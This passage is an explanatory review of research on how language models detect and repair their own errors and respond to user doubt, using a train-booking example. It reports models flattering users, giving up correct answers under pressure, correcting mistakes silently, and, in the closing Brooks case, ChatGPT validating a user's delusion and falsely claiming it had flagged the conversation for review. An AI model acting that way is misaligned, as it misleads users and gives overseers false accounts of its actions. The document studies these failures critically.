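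So these models could establish the facts together but were worse at keeping to what they had agreed, or at reopening an agreement that could be better. The models may have broken some agreements deliberately, because doing so could sometimes earn them more, and Yao and colleagues say they can't fully separate this from misunderstanding. They didn't test human pairs, so we can't tell from this game whether people would have done better.

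## Whether models correct their own earlier mistakes unprompted

An assistant that guesses a date without asking can still catch the mistake later. Suppose it takes "next Friday" to mean the 11th and finds a train and a hotel for that day. The user then asks for a restaurant and adds that their brother lands on the 18th and will join them for dinner. The user hasn't objected to the date and may not have noticed it. A good travel agent would say, "I took next Friday to mean the 11th, but it sounds as though you're going on the 18th, so the train and the hotel need to change too."

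A model, like a human speaker, makes a self-initiated repair when it flags an error in one of its earlier replies and revises whatever depended on it, without any sign from the user that something is wrong.

Several other behaviours look similar to unprompted repair. A reasoning model may start with the 11th in its thinking and change it to the 18th before it answers, so the mistake never enters the conversation. If a model redoes an answer because the user told it to check or asked "Are you sure?", the user started the repair. A model may also correct the date silently, booking the restaurant for the 18th without mentioning the change and leaving the user with a train ticket for the wrong week.

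### Five parts of a repair

A complete repair has five parts:

| Part | In the train conversation |
|---|---|
| Detecting the error | The 18th doesn't fit the existing bookings |
| Locating it | The first reply read "next Friday" as the 11th, and the hotel only copied that date |
| Correcting it | The trip is on Friday 18 December |
| Tracing its consequences | The train and the hotel both have to change |
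| Telling the user | "I booked the 11th, but it sounds as though you meant the 18th" |

If a model managed each of the five parts of a repair 80 percent of the time, given that it had managed the earlier parts, it would complete the whole repair about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Most experiments test only one or two parts, so a model can do well in them and still rarely complete a repair.

### Checking on request

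*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that models can recognise their own mistakes. The researchers put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" before working anything out. Most of their answers were wrong, and they then invented facts to support them. GPT-4, for example, answered that 10,733 isn't prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, but in a new conversation it correctly answered that 10,733 isn't divisible by 3. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its false claims in this way, and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. Zhang and colleagues call such claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model makes them to stay consistent with an earlier mistake.

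These figures somewhat overstate how well models detect their own mistakes. They cover only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. Someone also had to pick out the doubtful claim and ask about it. GPT-4 admitted a mistake and revised its answer unprompted in only a limited number of cases.

Snowballing also occurs in newer models, though the evidence comes from small ones. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that, in factual answers from Qwen3 models, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. In answers with both kinds of claim, it was 1.08 times as likely for the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely for the largest, which has 8 billion parameters.

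*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that asking models to review their answers made them less accurate. (This team is separate from the two called Huang and colleagues in earlier sections.) GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 school maths problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one review. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the right answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so a correct answer could never turn into a wrong one. With the same help, GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems rose to 97.5 percent.

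Some arithmetic shows why reviewing is risky. If A is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers it fixes and b the share of right answers it spoils, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × f − A × b

At 95.5 percent accuracy, only 4.5 answers in a hundred are wrong, so a review that fixes half of them still lowers accuracy if it makes more than 2.4 percent of the right answers wrong. The same applies to unprompted repair, so an assistant that is nearly always right about dates needs very good judgement about when to withdraw one.

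Part of the difficulty is finding the error. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) found that models were poor at finding mistakes in reasoning but could correct them once told where they were. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models also struggle to locate mistakes in students' solutions, even when given a correct solution for comparison.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured error detection and correction separately in three older models, using 500 maths problems. GPT-3.5 detected 82 percent of its wrong solutions but corrected only 27 percent when asked to check them. Claude 3 Haiku detected 10 percent and corrected 29 percent, presumably in some cases by solving the problem again without detecting the mistake. The user then gets a right answer, but a model that hasn't detected its mistake can't explain what was wrong or which other answers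 it affected.

Li also had the models say where they thought their mistake was and then try again with that hint. Correction rates fell to 16 percent for GPT-3.5 and 13 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. This is compatible with the 2023 result, since a hint helps only if it points to the right place, and the models wrote these hints themselves. The third model, DeepSeek-Chat, went from fixing 5 of its 30 errors to fixing 8, although Li writes that hints hurt all three models. Thirty errors are too few to support Li's claim that stronger models correct fewer of their mistakes.

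### The same mistake in someone else's text

Do models miss their own mistakes because they don't know better? Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter writes "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

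blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A model has a blind spot of 0 percent if it does equally well whether a mistake is in the user's message or its own reply, and 100 percent if it never recovers from a mistake in its own reply. Fourteen open models without reasoning averaged 64.5 percent. On school maths, they reached the right answer 88 percent of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 18 percent when it was in their own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller gap, with 97 percent in the first case and 66 percent in the second.

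The models could fix many of these mistakes, since adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89 percent on average. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which seldom show someone making a mistake and then correcting it.

The experiment doesn't quite match a conversation, though. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model starts a new turn, but when it is in the model's reply, the model continues a turn that already looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the mistake from the effect of where it appears. Neither case matches that of an assistant asked for a restaurant, which starts a new turn after making its own mistake in an earlier one.

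The planted mistakes may also be easier to fix than natural ones. Small models corrected only 4 to 11 percent of their own natural mistakes, even when Tsui presented those mistakes as the user's.

Nam and colleagues came closer to a real conversation by planting wrong answers in earlier turns. Models that could solve a problem did not always recover from those answers. For GPT-4.1, accuracy on a problem without the planted answers hardly predicted accuracy with them (a correlation of 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). It was a better predictor for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

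### Taking back an answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models withdraw their own mistakes without being asked to. They asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. If a model wrongly answered "Hillary Clinton", they let it continue writing to see whether it would take the answer back. They kept only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong, for example by answering correctly when asked separately where Clinton was born.

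Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters withdrew between 11 and 26 percent of these answers. On harder questions, which asked for the child of a given parent, they withdrew between 1.5 and 15 percent. Between 77 and 99 percent of the withdrawn answers were wrong, so the models rarely withdrew correct answers but too often failed to withdraw wrong ones. A withdrawal counted even if the model never found the right answer, so the experiment tests whether models notice and report their mistakes, not whether they correct them.

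Yang and Jia also trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal numbers, to estimate whether the model was treating a statement as true. Right after giving these answers, the models mostly seemed to treat them as true, although they answered the separate questions correctly. Shifting the internal numbers towards "false" made the models withdraw more than 70 percent of their answers, including some correct ones. This is evidence that a model's internal judgement of whether an answer is true controls whether it takes the answer back, and that this judgement is often wrong when the model has just made a mistake.

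*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a probe could separate right from wrong maths solutions fairly well, scoring 0.79 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. In 65 percent of wrong solutions, the probe indicated an error while the model stated high confidence. Using this signal to adjust the model's internal numbers improved accuracy by 4 percent at most. A model can evidently contain information about an error without reporting it or being able to fix it.

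### Whether longer reasoning solves the problem

Much of this evidence comes from models that answer without extended reasoning. Reasoning models often write things like "Wait, that's not right", so they might have solved the problem already. In Tsui's tests, they generally had little or no blind spot. One version of Llama, trained on examples of reasoning, solved school maths problems correctly 92 percent of the time after a mistake in its own reply and 89 percent after the same mistake in the user's message. Wrong answers in the history also didn't affect the reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

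However, much of this benefit seems to come from making fewer mistakes in the first place. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models, looking at what happened after the model first reached an answer. Over 90 percent of the later checks confirmed the existing answer, and usually under 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. Checking took up 17 to 48 percent of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 points to accuracy.

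These figures make correction look rarer than it is. Most of the first answers may have been right, in which case confirming them was correct. If a model gets 80 percent right at first, a net gain of 3 points means it fixes at least about one in seven of its mistakes, and more if it also spoils some right answers. Kang and colleagues also didn't count mistakes that a model fixed before reaching its first answer. But training two smaller models on examples with more checking also suggested that correction after the first answer adds little. It raised their accuracy by about 4 points, nearly all of which came from better first answers.

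Reasoning models don't always recover after recognising a mistake. Cheng and colleagues found that when two Nemotron models correctly judged a draft to be wrong, they recovered most of their normal accuracy or even exceeded it, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without the draft. Repeatedly revising its own answers gradually lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, while taking a majority vote over separate attempts raised it. These problems may not apply to the strongest models, which wrong drafts harmed much less.

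Corrections inside the reasoning can also be silent. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested for silent correction by planting mistakes in the reasoning. On school maths, models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer with the mistake still in place 55 to 78 percent of the time, and openly corrected it less than 6 percent of the time. They may have fixed the mistake internally, or ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again.

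Models seem to correct their mistakes silently less often in natural reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched for silent corrections and found no convincing cases, except on problems the models had probably seen in training. Training may also affect whether models admit failure at all. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found such admissions unstable under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks.

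In the simple model of live errors, longer reasoning mainly lowers p, the rate of new errors, and sometimes a, the rate at which errors lead to further errors. Its effect on r, the rate of repair, looks smaller and varies more between models. This would help explain why reasoning gave o3 and DeepSeek-R1 no advantage in Laban and colleagues' conversations, where models often answered before they had the facts.

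### Diagnoses that change as evidence arrives

The most encouraging results come from medicine. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 1,035 cases piece by piece, with details such as the patient's background, symptoms and test results. In one condition, the models saw the question and the possible diagnoses at the start. They were told to wait until they knew enough, but could answer at any point and change their answer later.

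Over 55 percent of answers came within the first two turns. In 99.9 percent of cases, the medical model Med42-70B answered before it had any information about the patient. Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an answer. When they arrived early, GPT-5-mini answered immediately in 75 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent when they arrived midway.

The models often changed their first answers, though, and Fang and colleagues report how often they did so in each direction. Dividing those figures by the shares of wrong and right first answers gives the last two columns of this table, which covers 600 of the cases:

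| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers put right | Right first answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 85% | 2% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 80% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 80% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 93.2% | 50% | 1% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 56% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.2% | 29.8% | 15% | 44% |

GPT-5-mini's final score was close to the 95.5 percent it scored when given all the information at once. Claude corrected fewer wrong answers, perhaps because it tended to wait longer before answering, when less evidence was still to come. The percentages exclude the 22 percent of cases in which Claude gave no diagnosis. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, would have scored higher if it had kept its first answers.

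This seems to conflict with the finding that models stick to their earlier replies. The results may differ because a diagnosis is a choice from a short list, so the model has no long solution to reuse. The models were also explicitly allowed to revise their answers, and each new piece of evidence was directly relevant to the question.

Fang and colleagues call these changes self-correction, but new evidence prompted the revisions, and many of the first answers were probably premature rather than careless. They also counted changed answers but did not measure whether the model told the user that its earlier diagnosis was wrong, which a patient who had already started treatment would need to know.

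The evidence also arrived whether or not the model asked for it. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models had to gather the evidence themselves, and their accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower than with a complete patient record. Depending on the model, 45 to 100 percent of consultations ended too early. A model that stops looking for evidence may never find the fact that would have led it to change its answer.

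### When nothing looks wrong

Many of these tests involve a mistake that a reader could find by checking the text, such as 1 + 1 = 3. GPT-5.2's apology for the Wikipedia passages shows that it can speak up unprompted when the history is obviously wrong. In the train conversation, nothing looks false before the user mentions the 18th. The 11th of December is a Friday, the train exists and the hotel has rooms. Until then, longer reasoning can only reveal that "next Friday" is ambiguous.

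The remark about the brother can lead the assistant to correct the date, but only if it isn't already too sure of the 11th. By the earlier formula, if the user notices a wrong date half the time, two mentions without an objection should leave the assistant 86 percent sure of the 11th. Suppose that a user travelling on the 18th is 30 times as likely to make the remark as one travelling on the 11th. The odds of the 18th against the 11th then rise from 1:6 to 5:1, which makes the 18th 83 percent likely. But if the assistant has become 99 percent sure of the 11th by rereading its own replies, the same remark raises the 18th only to 23 percent, and the assistant will probably carry on with the wrong date. The figures are invented, but they show how unjustified confidence can keep a model from noticing a mistake despite evidence of it.

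The assistant must then find where the mistake began. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that keeps only flights before six. The user's rejection of the suggested flight shows that the suggestion was wrong, but not which earlier interpretation caused the error. This is one reason to use a separate procedure for locating errors. The remark about the brother is more helpful because it contains a date, though the assistant still has to connect it with "next Friday" and not just with dinner.

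The experiments leave some parts of such a repair largely untested:

| Experiment | Parts tested | What prompts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Detecting | A separate question about the claim |
| Huang and colleagues | Detecting and correcting together | A request to review the answer |
| Li | Detecting and correcting, with the model's own attempt at locating as a hint | A request to check the solution |
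| Tsui | Correcting, and redoing later steps of the same solution | Nothing, but the experimenter planted most of the mistakes |
| Yang and Jia | Detecting and telling | Nothing |
| Kang and colleagues | Correcting before the reply | Nothing |
| Fang and colleagues | Correcting | New evidence, with permission to revise |

Only Tsui's longer maths problems require a model to trace the consequences of a mistake, and only within one solution. None of the seven includes actions from earlier turns that would also need correcting, such as train and hotel bookings. Suppose an assistant booked both for the 11th by mistake, then reserved a table for the correct date, the 18th, without changing the earlier bookings. It would still get full marks in a test that scored only its last reply.

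## How models respond when the user signals a problem

Suppose the user does notice a problem. The assistant has chosen a train, a hotel and a restaurant for Friday 11 December, but the user wants to travel on the 18th and writes "Are you sure?" The assistant has to recognise that the user is signalling a problem, find out what it is, and decide whether to change anything. It could miss the signal and reply that the restaurant has excellent reviews, check the opening hours but not the date, or apologise and move the whole trip to the 12th.

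The user's wording determines how much the assistant has to work out alone:

| The user writes | What the assistant still has to work out |
|---|---|
| "That's sooner than I thought" | Whether this is an objection, what it is about, and whether it is justified |
| "Are you sure?" | What the user doubts, and whether the doubt is justified |
| "Are you sure about the 11th?" | Whether the doubt is justified |
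| "Shouldn't it be the 18th?" | Whether the suggestion is right |
| "No, I meant the 18th" | Which bookings depended on the date |

If a user booking a train says "No, I meant the 18th", the assistant should accept the correction at once, because users know what they meant. "Shouldn't 7 times 8 be 54?" looks much the same, but the assistant should keep its answer of 56, because the user has no special authority over multiplication. A model that always gives way, or never does, will get one of these cases wrong.

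### Whose turn contains the trouble

"Are you sure?" can occupy two different positions. If the assistant misread the timetable, the trouble source is in its reply, and the user starts a repair in the next turn, as Al did with "Wait-er?" If the trouble source is the user's own phrase "next Friday", the question comes in third position, after a reply that has revealed the misunderstanding.

A user who writes only "Are you sure?" in third position, after the assistant's reply has shown a misunderstanding, signals a problem without saying what they meant. Mostovaia and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Third position repair*, call the missing part the repair proper. Without it, the assistant has to go back to the original request and notice for itself that a phrase such as "next Friday" was ambiguous.

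Mostovaia and Pfeiffer also point out that a listener can understand every word and still mistake what the speaker was doing. In one recorded phone call, a speaker starts to end the conversation, and the other person takes this as a reproach. An assistant could make a similar mistake if a user said "The hotel is quite far from the station" just to remark on the distance. Cancelling the booking would then create a new problem.

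### Recognising a request for repair

Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025), in *Mm, Wat?*, trained a program to detect repair requests in spoken Dutch. In their recordings, 19 pairs of people took turns describing odd geometric objects to each other, and a listener might request repair by asking whether a disc was horizontal. A version that used only a language model's representation of the words had an F1 score of 78.9 out of 100, and one that used only an audio model's representation of the sound scored 70.6. Combining the two with measures of grammar, repetition, pitch, loudness and pauses raised the score to 94.6.

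A working assistant would do worse. Some of the measures come from the turn after the request, in which the other speaker resolves the trouble, but an assistant has to recognise the request before it replies. The researchers also chose roughly as many ordinary segments as repair requests, whereas requests are much rarer in real talk. In the test, about 93 percent of the segments the program flagged were real requests. If only one segment in fifty were a request and the program made errors at the same rates, only about one flag in five would be right. Typed conversations also lack pitch and loudness, so the user has to put the trouble into words.

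Language models also have trouble identifying conversational repairs. In *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2026) asked models to label repairs in two sets of recordings. The models' labels agreed only weakly with those of human annotators, particularly on which utterances signalled trouble. The models relied more on word patterns than on context, and gave plausible but misleading explanations for their labels. These problems are a reason for caution about studies that use a model to count repairs, including the study of real chats by Shaikh and colleagues.

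The two sets also show how much repair requests vary between settings. *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (2026) reports 47 requests in seven hours of French conversation over video, or about one every nine minutes, and nearly half were open ones like "Huh?" Eight hours of the Dutch object game contained 378, or about one every 1.3 minutes, and in 83 percent of them the listener offered an understanding for the speaker to confirm. The languages, tasks and media all differ, so video may not be the cause. A program trained on the Dutch game would have few examples of the open requests that were common in the French conversations, which give the least information about what went wrong.

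### Acting on a correction

Early models often failed to handle even corrections like "No, I meant the 18th", where both the problem and the new date are clear. In *No that's not what I meant*, Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues (2023) built the first large collection of third-position repairs for testing this. They took 3,305 ambiguous questions, paired each with an answer to one reading, and asked people to write a correction that would get an answer to the other reading. In one exchange, the user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, the system names Elsa, who becomes queen, and the user explains that they meant the younger sister.

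One study compared the answer GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave to a corrected question asked directly with its answer after the whole exchange, including the correction. The study left out questions that the model couldn't answer even when asked directly. The two answers matched exactly in only 11.7 percent of cases, or 31.9 percent when the prompt included ten examples of such repairs. Exact matching is strict, and it treated "Ministry of Information" and "British Ministry of Information" as different answers. In other cases the model was plainly wrong, as when it named a different actor for the same film.

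Balaraman and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did badly because its training text contained few repairs of this kind. All their corrections came immediately after the mistaken reply, so the test doesn't cover corrections made several turns later. *Repairs in a Block World* (2024) extended the idea to models that process images, which must choose a different block after the user corrects them.

Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, examined corrections more closely in conversations with GPT-3.5. They told it that they had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke". The model assumed that the violin had broken. They then tried several versions of the next message:

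- When the user said that they hadn't meant the violin and that the bottle had broken, the model apologised and described the accident correctly.
- When the user said that "the other thing" had broken and mentioned pieces of glass, the model apologised but wrote that a bottle had been dropped, which contradicts the original message.
- When the user only mentioned pieces of glass, the model gave advice about broken glass and never acknowledged that it had previously assumed the violin broke.

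The last of these is a silent correction. Pütz and Esposito conclude that a chatbot can take part in repair without understanding what the repair is about, partly by reusing the user's wording. Their evidence is a handful of exchanges with one old model, and some differences between its replies may be due to chance, since it generated a new reply each time. Still, rewording the correction is a sensible test. If an assistant moves the trip after "No, I meant the 18th" but not after "No, the Friday after that", it has learned little about handling corrections in general.

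A vaguer complaint, such as "That's not what I wanted", may refer to any of several earlier turns. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* treats the response as a trade-off, because keeping a wrong assumption or discarding a correct one can prolong the recovery. An assistant that discards everything it had understood about the trip gets rid of the wrong date, but the user may then have to repeat the destination and budget.

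### Three follow-ups to 5,111 maths problems

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) ran the fullest test of how models respond to doubt, using 2,511 maths problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. In one unanswerable problem, Faye arranges her pencils and crayons in 16 rows with −6 crayons in each. A good reply would point out the flaw in the question. They counted a reply as right if it gave the correct number for an answerable problem or declined to give a number for an unanswerable one.

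They put every problem to five models and then continued each conversation in three separate ways:

- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

They chose 36 because it is a plausible size for an answer but was not the right answer to any of the problems. Five models and 5,111 problems gave 25,555 first replies, and the three follow-ups gave 76,665 more. The ranges in this table cover the three follow-ups:

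| Model | First reply right, answerable | First reply right, unanswerable | Right answers kept, answerable | Wrong answers put right, answerable | Wrong answers put right, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | roughly 5–10% | roughly 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | roughly 5–10% | roughly 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 12–24% | 13–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 62–70% | 45–52% |
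| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | up to 62% | roughly 20–30% |

All five models did well on the answerable problems at first, but on the unanswerable ones they gave a number more than half the time. The instruction to put the final answer in a box may have contributed to this. Between 42 percent (Phi-4) and 70 percent (Claude) of the wrong first replies to unanswerable problems mentioned the flaw but gave a number anyway. These shares are rough because they come from a simple program that was right about 75 percent of the time. They fit Su and Cardie's finding that models recognise many ambiguous questions but still answer them.

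GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their right answers to answerable problems, but they also kept between 72 and 92 percent of their wrong answers, depending on the model, the type of problem and the follow-up. Telling GPT-4o which answer was in doubt made almost no difference.

DeepSeek's model, a smaller Llama model trained on the output of the full DeepSeek-R1, had the opposite problem. It corrected most of its mistakes on answerable problems but also abandoned between 31 and 43 percent of its right answers. Mistral's responses depended heavily on the wording of the follow-up. It kept 92 percent of its right answers when the follow-up named the answer in doubt, but only about 63 percent after a plain "Are you sure?" or the suggestion of 36.

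Claude kept 98 percent of its right answers to answerable problems whatever the follow-up, although Lachenmaier and colleagues call it a second-guesser that tends to overcorrect. Most of its changes came on unanswerable problems. It corrected 34 to 46 percent of its wrong replies to these after the two neutral follow-ups, but only 13 percent after "Shouldn't it be 36?" After that question, it answered "36" to 1,127 of the 2,600 unanswerable problems, about 200 times as often as after the neutral follow-ups. Only about 580 of those answers could have replaced wrong ones, so the other 500 or more must have come from conversations in which Claude had rightly declined to give a number.

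GPT-4o hardly ever took up the suggestion of 36. So stubbornness protected it from a misleading user but also left its own mistakes uncorrected.

The positions described earlier can explain the difference between the two kinds of problem. If the model makes a slip in an answerable problem, the trouble source is in its own reply, and it can find the slip by redoing the sum. If the problem has no answer, the trouble source is in the user's question, and redoing the sum doesn't help. The follow-up "Shouldn't it be 36?" makes the trouble source even harder to find, because it implies that the question was fine and only the number was wrong.

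The study includes few mistakes on answerable problems. Claude made only about 50, so the difference between 12 and 24 percent in the table comes from about six problems. The study also covers only maths, and all five models now have successors.

### Why both kinds of change matter

Pütz and Esposito asked GPT-3.5 whether 9,791 is a prime number. It is, but the model said no and offered 97 × 101 as proof, although that equals 9,797. After "Are you sure?", it apologised and said that 9,791 was prime. This would have looked like a successful repair if the test had ended there, but when they asked "Are you now sure?", the model apologised again and went back to its first answer.

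On yes-or-no questions, a model that changes its answer whenever a user expresses doubt will correct every wrong answer and spoil every right one. The effect on accuracy depends on both kinds of change, as it does when a model reviews its own answers, so researchers need to report both. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) warns that the two percentages are taken from different totals. If a model was right 90 percent of the time at first, spoiling 20 percent of its right answers and fixing 50 percent of its wrong ones lowers its accuracy by 13 points.

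Whether DeepSeek overcorrects depends on how often it was wrong to begin with. It initially got 95 percent of the answerable problems right, so it had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The rates above imply that its accuracy fell to about 62 percent. (Lachenmaier and colleagues report 37 percent in a summary, which doesn't fit their detailed figures.) On the unanswerable problems, the same tendency to change its answers raised its accuracy from 18 to 54 percent.

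Newer models differ just as much. *Certainty robustness* (2026) asked "Are you sure?" after each answer and counted how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong. Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven wrong answers and changed two right ones to wrong, so its total rose from 169 right answers to 174. Another model corrected six but changed 72 right answers to wrong, and its total fell from 133 to 67. Counting only the corrections would have made the two models look about equally good at repair.

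### Evidence and insistence

How much should a model's confidence fall when a user objects? It depends on how much likelier users are to object to a wrong answer than to a right one:

odds of being wrong after the objection = odds before × P(objection, if wrong) / P(objection, if right)

Suppose users are ten times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. If a model is right 97 percent of the time on a type of problem, an objection raises the chance that its answer is wrong from 3 percent to about 24 percent, which is a good reason to check the answer but not to abandon it. If the model is right only 18 percent of the time, an objection raises that chance from 82 percent to 98 percent. The real ratio depends on how often users object at all. In Lachenmaier and colleagues' experiment it was exactly one, because every answer got the same three follow-ups. The doubt they expressed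 was therefore no evidence of a mistake, and a model could improve only by working through the problem again.

*Not One Belief* (2026) tested the effect of the user's disagreement separately from the effect of the information that came with it. Repeating the question or agreeing with the model left nearly all errors in place. An objection with no content ("I think that's wrong") made answers unstable but didn't move them towards any particular answer. Stating the correct answer led to many corrections, whether or not the user also told the model it was wrong, but stating a plausible wrong answer turned many right answers wrong. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B, usually copied the user's answer word for word when they corrected themselves.

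So when one of these small open models corrects a wrong answer, it may just have copied what the user said. This hardly matters in the train example, where the user knows the date, but it matters a lot when the user is asking for a fact they don't know.

A user's insistence can also outweigh evidence in the model's context. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models texts that contained all the evidence for the right answer and added a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion came from an insistent user, accuracy fell by 12.6 points for gpt-oss and 32.9 points for Nemotron, compared with no suggestion. When it was a confident statement by an assistant, Nemotron lost 102 right answers and gained 18, a net fall of 16.1 points.

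When the models gave way, they didn't always adopt the user's answer. Of the 468 questions that gpt-oss answered correctly without a suggestion, it failed to answer 67 correctly when the user insisted on a wrong answer. It adopted the user's answer in 19 of those cases, declined to answer in 34, gave a different wrong answer in 12, and gave no single answer in 2. Counting only cases where a model repeats the user's claim would therefore miss most of the harm in this experiment.

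Stronger models also change their answers when shown an argument for a different one. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The share of answers changed ranged from 17.5 percent to 97.3 percent across the models. Strong models get most of these questions right at first, so a model that changed nearly all its answers must have abandoned many correct ones. Longer arguments made little difference on average. All seven models changed their answers more often when the argument appeared to be their own, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, which is another sign that models give extra weight to their own earlier words.

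*Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is lack of space to think. In three small open models, a probe learned to predict whether a model would correct a wrong answer after pushback. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the same probe also predicted whether the model would give up a right answer, scoring 0.57 to 0.69, where chance is 0.5. When two of the models had 1,024 tokens, the probe's predictions about right answers were mostly close to chance. Correcting a mistake and caving in both seem to have come from a general readiness to change answers when replies were short, but they were apparently separate behaviours when the models had room to work through the problem.

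### Agreeing in order to please

A model that gives up a right answer because a user objected is often being sycophantic. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) defines a sycophantic chatbot as one biased towards appeasing users by agreeing with them and validating their opinions. Not every overcorrection fits this definition. Claude was following a user's suggestion when it answered "36", but a model that switches to a random new number after "Are you sure?" has no suggested answer to agree with. It may be treating the user's doubt as a sign of error, or solving the problem again and getting it wrong.

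Sycophancy can also make a model keep a wrong answer. This can happen when the user hopes the answer is true and asks only for reassurance, unlike in the maths experiments, where the user doubted the model's answer. The model's tendencies to agree with the user and to continue from its own earlier replies then both favour keeping the answer, and nothing pushes towards a correction.

### The Brooks conversation

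In 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father and business owner in Toronto with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics with enormous powers. He had previously used it for things like recipes and financial advice. The exchange took place over 21 days. Futurism, drawing on the original report in the *New York Times*, gives its length as 300 hours and about 3,000 pages, or more than 14 hours a day on average. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, puts it at more than a million words. Brooks came to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger and that its fate depended on him.

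In an account of several such conversations, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that Brooks repeatedly asked for confirmation and that ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. One of his questions began "You're not just hyping me up, right". He was clearly signaling a possible problem and naming its likely cause, but his wording also invited a yes, and ChatGPT reassured him.

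Of the three tasks from the beginning of this section, ChatGPT failed at basing its answer on evidence. It could have tested the formula on a case with a known result, or said that the claims had no support outside the conversation. Instead, it treated Brooks's request to check as a request for comfort. It recognised that he wanted confirmation, since it kept providing it, and the trouble source was easy to find because the later claims, including the danger to infrastructure, depended on the mathematics being sound.

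Repeated reassurance can convince somebody who is asking sensible questions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* presents a formal model in which sycophancy can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. As a rough illustration of how this might happen, suppose a user thinks a chatbot is twice as likely to call a real discovery real as a false one. If the user treats ten reassurances as independent, they multiply the user's odds that the discovery is real by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. But if the chatbot would have given the same reassurance either way, the odds shouldn't change, however many reassurances it gives. The replies also weren't independent, because ChatGPT wrote each one after reading text in which it had already endorsed the discovery.

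Brooks stopped believing ChatGPT after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. He then confronted ChatGPT and told it to report itself to its maker, OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely said that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review" and that it had submitted several critical flags. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript with Brooks's permission, found the claim so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to report conversations. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

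ChatGPT's response to the strongest objection in the conversation was another failed repair. It accepted that something was wrong and appeared to give Brooks what he demanded, but it changed nothing outside the chat. The assistant in the train example would fail in the same way if it apologised and said it had moved the booking to the 18th, but never contacted the railway.

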